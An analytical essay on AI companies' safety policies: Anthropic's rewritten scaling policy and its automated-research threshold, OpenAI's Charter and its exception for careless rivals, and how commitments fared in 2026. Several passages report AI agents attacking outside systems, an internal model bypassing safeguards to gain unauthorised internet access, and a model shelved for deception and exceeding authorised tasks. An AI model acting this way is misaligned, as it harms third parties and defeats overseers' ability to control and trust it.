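In April, after readers noticed this, Anthropic added two sentences to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). The company wrote that nothing in the appendix prevents it from taking cautious steps in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic presented this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. That is correct, but every company is free to pause. The new wording may reflect what Anthropic's leaders would do, but the commitment would be almost impossible to break, because a company that held one serious meeting about pausing and then carried on would have kept its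 word.

### Going ahead because others are

If Anthropic goes ahead in a case like this, it may rely on what it calls marginal risk analysis, arguing that its own models add relatively little danger given the danger that other developers' models unavoidably pose. The 2023 footnote had ruled out very similar reasoning.

Anthropic kept part of that footnote. To decide whether a model could help with new biological weapons, it still compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's progress can't make an Anthropic model look less dangerous than it is. But when Anthropic decides whether to accept the danger it has measured, it may now take rivals into account.

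Anthropic must disclose more if it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. In its next Risk Report, it must compare its models' abilities and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how far the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the good it expects to do by keeping or improving its models, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

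Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve a Risk Report. When marginal risk was a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must also approve it.

This is a kind of escape clause, but using it has drawbacks for Anthropic. The company would have to state publicly that the AI industry, including Anthropic, was exposing the world to a high risk. Customers, regulators and prospective shareholders would read that statement. Two bodies would have to approve the decision, and a trustee who disagreed could refuse. If Anthropic's leaders wanted to avoid all this enough, they might build the safeguard instead.

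The clause has weaknesses too. Anthropic decides whether the industry's risk is high and whether the comparison with rivals played a major part. The policy also doesn't say how much safer Anthropic would have to be than its rivals. And the board and the Trust approve the Risk Report, which comes out every three to six months, rather than the release of a model. So Anthropic could put a model to use and have them approve its reasoning some weeks later.

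Anthropic does not seem to have needed the clause for the dangers it published most about in 2026. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from models with bad goals of their own is low in absolute terms, because strong hidden faults are unlikely and Anthropic's safeguards would probably catch the rest. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was low for the models of mid-July. A developer that can argue that its risk is low has no need to point to its rivals, so the procedure will matter when Anthropic can no longer make that argument.

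### Had Anthropic called its policy binding?

Anthropic's critics object more to how the company described its old policy than to the new one. Many of them had understood the old policy as a promise to stop, and they say Anthropic's staff encouraged that reading. Some had taken jobs, given advice or softened their opposition because of it, or could have done so.

Holden Karnofsky defends the change by arguing against rigid commitments, though he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Anthropic can also point out that the policy was always open to amendment. The 2023 version includes a procedure for changing it, and Anthropic said it would update the policy as it learned more.

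The 2023 text supports the critics, however. Anthropic wrote of its ASL-3 commitments that "we expect these to be difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. It eventually carried out those commitments, so the phrase doesn't prove that it broke its word. But the pledge to pause covered every level, including those Anthropic had yet to define. Anthropic also said it expected most changes to be "incremental", such as adding a new level. Somebody who relied on the policy in 2023 could reasonably think that Anthropic might adjust the safeguards, but had little reason to think it would drop the promise to pause until they were in place.

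Anthropic had also foreseen the main difficulty. It wrote in 2023 that meeting the higher levels "may sometimes require research or technical breakthroughs", and that this was why the policy implied a commitment to pause. In 2026 it cited the difficulty of meeting those same levels as a reason for ending the commitment. By Kydland and Prescott's test, this part of the change looks like a plan that Anthropic abandoned when the difficulty it had foreseen came near.

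Other parts of the change look more like learning from experience. Anthropic had hoped that governments would see the danger as models approached the thresholds and would then require the same safeguards of everyone, but they mostly did not. It had also expected clearer results from its tests. A company that promised to act first because it believed others would follow has some excuse for changing course if they don't, though it would have a better one if it had written that belief into the promise.

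The timing of the change adds to the suspicion. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully do the work of a junior AI researcher, an ability that would have crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the thresholds. If a model had crossed the lower one, Anthropic would have had to do little that it wasn't already doing, but the higher one, a dramatic acceleration in the growth of AI's capabilities, would have required security against state-level thieves.

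Anthropic says it made the change before reaching the higher levels so that it could be open about the problem. Changing the rule first also avoided a breach that would have been almost certain if it had waited, and made it harder to argue that Anthropic should face consequences for changing its promise. One view in Mowshowitz's newsletter is that the old policy was unworkable but Anthropic should still answer for breaking it. That counts the amendment itself as a breach, which is debatable because the policy had rules for amending it. Whether Anthropic broke the promise or amended it probably doesn't matter much to someone who had turned down another job because of it.

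### The threshold of November 2026

Anthropic reached its new threshold for automated research less than nine months after the rewrite. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace its whole research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up progress in AI.

The faster progress counts only if Anthropic observes or expects a rate twice its baseline, and if it is plausible that automation is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, developers in a baseline year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, which together give a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, one year would bring as much progress as two such years, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

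The company had made this test harder to meet in July. In version 3.1, the baseline was the progress Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI. Version 3.4 also compares progress with the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had seen without such help. Previously, it was enough that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", but now that has to seem likely. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that progress which was only holding steady thanks to AI shouldn't count. The distinction is reasonable, but Anthropic introduced it when it was getting close to meeting the old test.

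The result was also close under the new test. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" and thought that most of the speed-up in 2025 had come from causes other than AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In the ninefold example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold improvement, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

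Anthropic announced its decision in documents for the sale of its shares. On 26 October it had warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and the models it expected to build rather than by how its existing models had performed. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

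Anthropic deserves credit for not waiting for proof. Most of the available measures describe past research, so a developer that waited for them could be well into an acceleration before it acted. The decision also went against the company's interest in looking safe just before it sold shares, although investors may have liked the news that its research was speeding up. But a decision based on forecasts is hard for anyone else to check. METR said Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing some information, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it made them to avoid helping other developers.

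Once the threshold is met, the plans in the company's own column apply. One is to have "eyes on everything", which means keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models. This matters because, according to the share documents, Anthropic "may lose visibility across certain processes" as AI does more of the work. But much of what the column calls for was already under way. The security research had begun by April, and Anthropic had met its goal for finding jailbreaks in October. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the company had activated part of its policy.

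It is less clear whether anything else followed. An outside review is compulsory when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, and the promises to delay also apply to such models. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the threshold. It had decided that the company had crossed the threshold, but a day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not. The promises to delay also cover a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so they could apply if the expected models were close. Anthropic didn't say which models it meant or when they would arrive. It said that it was "evaluating the implications".

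If the promises did apply, the next question was whether Anthropic had the lead. It does not claim to have one in the passages that Zinner quotes. It would have needed clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model, and there was little in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI was close behind or level, and Anthropic was withholding details of its progress in case they helped other developers catch up. The promise for careful competitors would have been no easier to trigger, because Anthropic would have needed strong evidence that all of its close rivals had contained the risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems a few months earlier.

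Anthropic was therefore most likely in the case where it had promised only to "strongly consider" a delay. Under version 2.2, a model that caused a dramatic acceleration would have needed security good enough to stop state-level thieves, and the company had committed not to train or deploy dangerous models without the required safeguards. Anthropic might still have carried on for a while, since it had not yet said that any existing model met the threshold, but it would have known what it had to finish before the next model met it. Version 3.4 includes security of about that standard in its recommendations to the industry.

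Anthropic has responded to the acceleration partly by asking for rules that would cover every developer. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company wrote in its October roadmap that policies against releasing dangerous models may also need to address the speed of research, and it set a January deadline for publishing proposals. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Anthropic's policy now leaves the decision to hold a model back mostly to the company itself.

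The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against dangerous AI, published a statement that month without waiting for the proposals. In it, leading figures condemned Anthropic for a "reckless race to recursive self-improvement", meaning the use of AI to build ever better AI. Techkoll reports that the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, joined in the criticism. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the critics could also have asked whether the company was about to break a promise to pause, but by November 2026 it had no clear promise to do so.

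## What do OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others say they will do if a rival is less careful?

OpenAI first made a promise about rivals in its 2018 Charter, five years before Anthropic's policy. It worried that the last stage of building AGI would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a careful rival, which it described as a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

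This promise removes the safety argument for racing when both developers are careful, but it doesn't apply if the project in front is careless. In the same 2018 document, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocating for safety would not be enough.

### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". A small disagreement about a rival's chances could decide whether the trigger had been met. If a careful rival has a 3 percent chance of succeeding in any given month, its chance within two years is about 52 percent, and OpenAI should stop competing. At 2 percent a month, the two-year chance is about 38 percent, and OpenAI can continue. Nobody can measure such a probability, and OpenAI named no outsider to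 estimate it.

OpenAI would also have to agree that the rival was careful. Each developer tends to think of itself as the careful one, so OpenAI might never agree. In practice, an outsider couldn't show that OpenAI had broken the promise unless OpenAI had already described a rival as both careful and likely to succeed.

The promise once had some legal weight. The agreement that governed OpenAI's commercial arm, as quoted by Not For Private Gain, a campaign about OpenAI's structure, put the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit. In October 2025, OpenAI turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions before agreeing not to object. Delaware News (2025) reported that the new company would have to use the Charter's principles in carrying out its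 mission. California asked for slightly less. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter, which the memorandum describes as the principles the company will use.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted this as a new commitment to stop and assist, and quoted a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the campaign also pointed out that the promise must be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it isn't. California could still sue OpenAI over the agreement. The judge would then have to decide whether a company that publishes a set of principles must also carry out a promise when it has given only a "typical" trigger for it.

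Six months later, Sam Altman published a new list of five principles that OpenAI says guide its work. The list does not include the promise to stop and assist, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman had recently written on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was "for no one to have the ring". Someone who believes that might well dislike a plan for the leading developers to unite behind a single project.

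However, OpenAI didn't withdraw the Charter, and its website still carried the old promise in August 2026. OpenAI also said in the new list that it would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". Altman did not explain there what had happened to the old promise, so a rival would be unwise to count on it.

### Lowering safeguards after a careless release

Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of its own models in an area if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the rival's model would raise the danger to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. For example, if a terrorist can get help with a weapon from one company's model, another company's refusal to help prevents less harm.

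OpenAI has set four conditions for using this exception. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

A rival's safeguards are easiest to check once it has released its model, because anyone can then try to jailbreak it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the short announcement of the policy, mentions only releases. The full framework also covers models that a rival has developed but not released. Hardly anyone outside the rival could inspect the safeguards on those models, so the public would have to take OpenAI's word about them.

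Public acknowledgement ought to be the easiest condition to check, but OpenAI set no deadline for it. OpenAI could make the announcement weeks after a release, which would give regulators and customers no chance to object beforehand.

The condition about overall risk leaves a lot to judgement. OpenAI counts an event as severe harm if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose a rival's model has raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 5,000 people from 1 percent to 4 percent, and looser safeguards at OpenAI would raise it to 4.2 percent. OpenAI's increase would mean ten more expected deaths a year, though it is small next to the rival's. If five developers each added the same amount, the risk would rise by a full percentage point, even though each might think it had made no meaningful difference.

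OpenAI also didn't specify how much more protective than the rival it would have to be. It promised to share information to support its claim, which would help outsiders judge OpenAI's safeguards, but they would need similar information from the rival to compare the two. Even then, there may be no clear answer, because one company might have better filters against misuse and the other better protection against theft, and each could sincerely believe it was ahead.

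The exception also covers Critical models, so it may even weaken OpenAI's promise to halt work on such a model until it has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI could arguably settle for a lower standard and end the halt sooner. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 document, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical thresholds. Because OpenAI had not published this standard, outsiders would find it hard to tell if OpenAI lowered it.

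### Who would check OpenAI's reasons?

An adjustment would presumably go through the same people as OpenAI's other decisions about safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. All three are part of OpenAI, and the framework doesn't require anyone outside the company to confirm that OpenAI has met the four conditions.

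The restructuring gave the Safety and Security Committee more independence. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General places the committee in the nonprofit that controls the company, and gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security decisions. Its chair can't sit on the company's board. The committee can stop a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it, and on these questions its members may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. So if OpenAI's leaders wanted to relax a safeguard because of a careless rival, the committee could refuse even if all four conditions held.

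Not For Private Gain welcomed these powers but doubted the committee would use them well. At the time, the same people sat on the boards of the nonprofit and the company, with one exception. The document that apparently defines the committee's powers isn't public. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which the campaign feared could bias decisions about releasing models. These concerns would matter most if a rival released a model carelessly, because OpenAI would then stand to lose most by being strict.

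Outsiders are now closer to being able to check OpenAI's half of the comparison. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They could test whether OpenAI's safeguards were as strong as it said. Confirming that they were stronger than a rival's would require similar access to the rival.

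### Has OpenAI used the exception?

OpenAI raised its requirements in the summer of 2026. It tightened the isolation and monitoring of its research after its agents broke into another company's systems and it found signs that Astra might be a Critical model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that the monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI did not cite careless rivals there as a reason to lower its requirements. Relying on the exception without telling anyone would have broken its own condition that it acknowledge this publicly.

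But a rival's behaviour can affect OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI using the exception. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", using public evidence of how other developers protect their models. OpenAI didn't attach the four conditions to this judgement. The group could decide that a safeguard was adequate partly because a rival had already made the world more dangerous, without having to call that an adjustment. It might also mistake a rival that keeps its protections secret for one that has none.

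This exception could change soon. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level in September 2026 under the old version. At the end of that month, OpenAI was still working on a framework to put its new practices into writing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the existing framework dated back to 2023, and quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". That need could support either stricter or more flexible rules. When OpenAI set out its plans for the rewrite in August, it didn't mention the exception for careless rivals.

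A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, might limit how far the company could lower its safeguards in the meantime. It explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. If a model's remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI won't deploy it without further safeguards, with no exception for careless rivals. The framework also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable, so a rival's conduct could influence that decision too.

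### Google DeepMind and the others

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists promises to halt development among the features that developers' frameworks share, but notes that each framework takes its own approach. The frameworks differ a good deal in how they treat rivals.

Google DeepMind's reservation was broader than OpenAI's. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework said that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless every developer of similarly capable models uses them. It therefore presented them as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that the company's own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

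The reasoning is strongest for security. If thieves can steal an equally capable model from a poorly guarded company, Google DeepMind's security does little to keep that capability from them. The reasoning is weaker for safeguards that stop a company's own model from causing harm by itself, which are useful whatever other companies do. Google DeepMind's reservation covered both. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind didn't promise in that passage to announce a change or to remain safer than the rival.

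Other companies took rivals into account when they defined danger. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe if the company couldn't reduce that risk enough. If a rival's model could already enable the same catastrophe, Meta could argue that its own was no longer unique. Microsoft's framework from the same month compared a model with the tools already available, including models that anyone can download. Amazon's threshold for chemical and biological weapons was likewise based on the help a model gave beyond existing tools and published research.

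With a moving baseline like this, a company may never have to invoke an exception. Suppose existing tools give an amateur a 2 percent chance of making a weapon, and a new model would raise that to 10 percent. If a rival first releases a model that raises it to 9 percent, the new model adds one percentage point instead of eight. It may now fall below the threshold, although it is as capable as before. OpenAI avoided this for biology by comparing models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic has fixed a similar baseline at 2023.

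The table compares the three companies that openly said rivals could affect what they do. Anthropic's column covers its procedure for going ahead when it judges that the whole industry poses a high risk.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Other relevant developers don't adopt similar protocols | Anthropic judges the industry's risk to be high and goes ahead partly because of rivals' models |
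| Evidence required | Rigorous confirmation, and a judgement that overall risk won't meaningfully rise | None specified in the passage | A comparison of its models and safeguards with its competitors' |
| Who decides | Company leaders, with oversight by a board committee | The company | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy; also the board and the Trust if rivals were a major factor |
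| Public notice | Yes, with no deadline | None promised in the passage | Yes, in the next Risk Report |
| Lowest permitted safeguard | More protective than the rival's | None specified in the passage | None set by comparison with rivals |

Of the three companies, only OpenAI has set a minimum that depends on the rival. Anthropic requires approval from more people. An exception that combined both requirements would be stricter than any these companies have written.

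### Does the least careful developer set the standard?

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's exception drew immediate criticism. The obvious objection is that such exceptions let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else, because careful companies can respond to its weak protections by weakening their own.

The exception may also reduce what a developer loses by being careless. If its competitors keep strict safeguards, its model stands out and governments and cautious customers can avoid it, but it stands out less once those competitors relax their safeguards.

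The defence of these exceptions is that a developer would probably lower its safeguards under enough pressure anyway, so it is better for everyone to know when. An escape clause with strict conditions can also restrain a developer more than an absolute promise that nobody believes. This defence works better for OpenAI, which accepted a minimum standard and a duty to tell the public, than for Google DeepMind, which said that its safeguards might change but not how far. Even OpenAI's minimum only requires its safeguards to stay above the rival's, by a margin it hasn't specified.

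A rule of staying slightly safer than the rival can fail even when both companies follow it sincerely. Suppose companies A and B each block 90 of every 100 dangerous requests, and each has promised to block at least 2 more than the other. Neither can see all of the other's protections, so each underestimates the number the other blocks by 6. Company A thinks B blocks 84, so it decides that blocking 86 is enough. B then makes the same mistake about A.

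| Who lowers its safeguards | How many it thinks its rival blocks | How many it now blocks itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 86 |
| B | 80 | 82 |
| A | 76 | 78 |
| B | 72 | 74 |

A and B both used to let through 10 dangerous requests in every 100. After two cuts each, A lets through 22 and B lets through 26. Each time, the company making the cut believed it was still the safer of the two.

If the companies could see each other's safeguards accurately, the decline would never start, because neither would find itself 2 ahead. A company whose rival actually blocked only 60 could go down to 62, but no further unless the rival got worse. Promising to stay at least 6 ahead would also help, because neither company's mistake about the other would then give it room to cut.

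OpenAI's other conditions should slow a decline like this one. Rigorous confirmation would make such mistakes smaller, and public notice would let people see one cut following another. The condition about overall risk would help most if OpenAI compared each cut with its original safeguards, because a cut of 4 might never look meaningful when compared only with the previous level. OpenAI also didn't promise to restore its old requirements if the rival improved, so a rival's temporary lapse could permanently lower OpenAI's standard.

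## When safety became expensive, what did developers do?

Since 2023, developers have made enough safety promises that outsiders can check some of them. Most required very little, so keeping them didn't show what a developer would do when safety meant a large sacrifice.

### Scoring the voluntary promises

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models, protecting their weights and publishing safety results. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on each, using only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the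 rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored lowest with 13. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they would probably have done anyway to sell the models. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

These figures measure what companies disclose. A company with excellent security might score zero because it didn't want to describe its defences to thieves. Half of the companies made no models that produce sound or pictures, so they earned the points for labelling such material without doing anything. More importantly, none of the eight commitments required a company to hold back a model because it was dangerous, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a company would hold one back.

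The Seoul commitments of 2024 included a promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks were too high. But signatories first had to publish a safety framework, and many didn't. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies, reported in February 2025 that signatories had fallen short. Nine months later, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty companies that had signed by then still had no framework, including all three Chinese companies.

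Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve frameworks that existed against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They graded the text of the promises and found much of it too vague for anyone to determine whether a company had kept its word.

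Developers also changed the text of these frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Of the significant changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a list of recommendations. Developers also added 173 new commitments. Counting those additions, just under half of all the changes weakened a framework.

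Zhu found that 64 percent of significant changes were either missing from the developer's own explanation of its revision or described there only in general terms. This was true of 70 percent of changes that weakened commitments and 52 percent of those that strengthened them. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite made 86 significant changes, 58 of which were not fully identified in its explanation. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for several smaller revisions, but not for this one.

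Zhu's percentages are approximate, because Anthropic's own Claude models did the first round of coding and the later checks, and Zhu was the only person who coded any of the changes. Still, the percentages suggest that any count of kept promises can mislead, because a developer that weakens a promise before it comes due can keep every promise in its current framework.

### Two promises that fell short

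In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was to work on how to control AI much smarter than people. Computing power was scarce, and whatever the team used could not go to products or to training new models. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team had never received close to 20 percent. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, had just resigned, writing that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after making the promise.

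The pledge was easier to keep than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's total later grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be 2 percent of it. OpenAI also hadn't said how much the team would get in each of the four years, so in 2024 it could have argued that the rest was still to come, but that was hard to argue once it had dissolved the team.

The other shortfall was in safety reports, which are much cheaper to produce. Companies had promised the White House that they would publish safety test results for important new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing it as experimental, and published a report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. This may have been consistent with the promise, since the original White House text covered only models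 more powerful than any then available. Google's case is harder to defend, because people were already using one of the most capable models in the world before the report came out.

*Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine providers publish numerical safety results, though nothing public ties those results to the exact model version customers are using. Reporting is much less demanding than a six-month halt, but it takes staff time just when a company is hurrying to launch, which may explain why developers did not fully keep even their promise to report.

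### Safeguards, a delayed release and a lost customer

Anthropic's stricter safeguards of May 2025 are the best example of a developer doing something costly because it had promised to. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei as saying they are strict enough that biologists joke about them and rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. But keeping that promise never forced Anthropic to hold back a model.

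Anthropic delayed the general release of its next big advance, the Mythos-class models. It had the first of them in February 2026 but waited until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence had access. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

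The promises to delay in the policy Anthropic adopted that February do not appear to have required this delay, because they apply only to models that can automate AI research. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety without a rule. But by Amodei's account the company was several months ahead, which made waiting much easier. Anthropic said in October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, about eight months after Mythos first existed. Anthropic could also keep using the models itself while customers waited. It had a business reason for caution too, because a wave of attacks using its newest product would have been terrible for the company.

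Anthropic lost a major customer the same month it finished its first Mythos-class models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the Pentagon blacklisted the company after a dispute over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Platformer argued that if Anthropic had given in, nothing would have stopped the Pentagon from building such systems with Claude, because the law placed so few limits on them.

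Anthropic refused to give in to the Pentagon, although it could have used a version of the race argument to justify doing so. The Pentagon could go to another developer with fewer scruples, and Anthropic might have had more influence over how the military used AI if it had kept the contract. The refusal shows that Anthropic doesn't always accept "somebody else will do it" as an excuse. However, losing a customer didn't stop it from training new models, so it could refuse the Pentagon and still try to lead. The refusal may also have helped it with staff and customers who disliked AI surveillance.

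### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in the summer of 2026, after their agents had attacked outside computer systems. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI was taking a two-week pause from some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had also paused some training, most of which had since resumed. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it had stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, along with some tests of the models' hacking abilities.

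The two pauses probably overlapped, though nobody could have coordinated them using public information. According to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Anthropic was the second leading developer to disclose such a pause, and its pause followed incidents that it reported in late July. OpenAI may therefore have decided to stop without knowing that its rival had stopped too. If Anthropic had announced its pause immediately, it could have made OpenAI's decision easier. It might also have learned how OpenAI would respond, which would have been useful evidence about whether the two could slow down together.

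OpenAI stopped again in the autumn. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that an internal model had bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, about eleven days. Lotz notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down brings a competitive disadvantage.

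This pause came less than three weeks after OpenAI had announced that Astra met its Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised a halt for models with that level of capability, but it attributed this pause to the failure of its safeguards. The pause shows that OpenAI will stop when something has visibly gone wrong, even with Anthropic close. But a company in that position has plenty of reason to stop even without a promise, because a model that escapes its controls can damage its developer's own systems, and another attack on outsiders could have led to lawsuits or new laws.

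Stopping is harder when a product is ready and nothing has gone wrong yet. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety there, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

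OpenAI shelved a model it had already paid to train, and its customers had to wait until November for the next one, GPT-6.2 Astra. The decision deserves a good deal of credit, because OpenAI's published framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and doesn't seem to have required it to drop a model for deceiving people. But a model that misleads its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have shelved it even without any concern about catastrophe.

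### Calvin and Amodei

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, challenged Anthropic's record in public. Anthropic had just been trying to answer criticism of a draft AI bill of its own that had leaked, and Calvin wrote on 19 October that its answer was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists nine things that Calvin held against the company:

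- a team designing its own chips
- deals for $500 billion of computing power
- the use of Claude to lead 26 percent of its AI development tasks
- heavy spending on speeding up AI research
- the February policy that dropped its unilateral promises to stop
- a separate, weaker compliance framework with nothing binding about models used inside the company
- a letter to Congress, later withdrawn, that blamed Claude's hacking incidents on a misconfiguration
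- the comment that "you can't do safety from second place"
- the draft bill, which would have overridden parts of state law

Amodei replied two days later with nine choices that he said had been good for safety and costly for the business: Anthropic's support for SB 53, California's AI safety law; its strict biological safeguards; the delayed release of Mythos; his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*; the clash with the Pentagon; support for export controls; a refusal to sell to companies based in China; detailed safety reports; and a gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. He thought the first four of Calvin's complaints described ordinary business, defended the policies criticized in two others as necessary for flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better.

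Calvin and Amodei were answering somewhat different questions. Calvin mostly listed how fast Anthropic was moving and what it had stopped promising, while Amodei listed what it had given up. A company can spend heavily on safety and still refuse to be the first to stop. Only one of Amodei's nine choices, the Mythos delay, held back a model while a rival might catch up. In the others, Anthropic gave up customers, money or political goodwill. Export controls may even help it against Chinese competitors, although they also close off a market.

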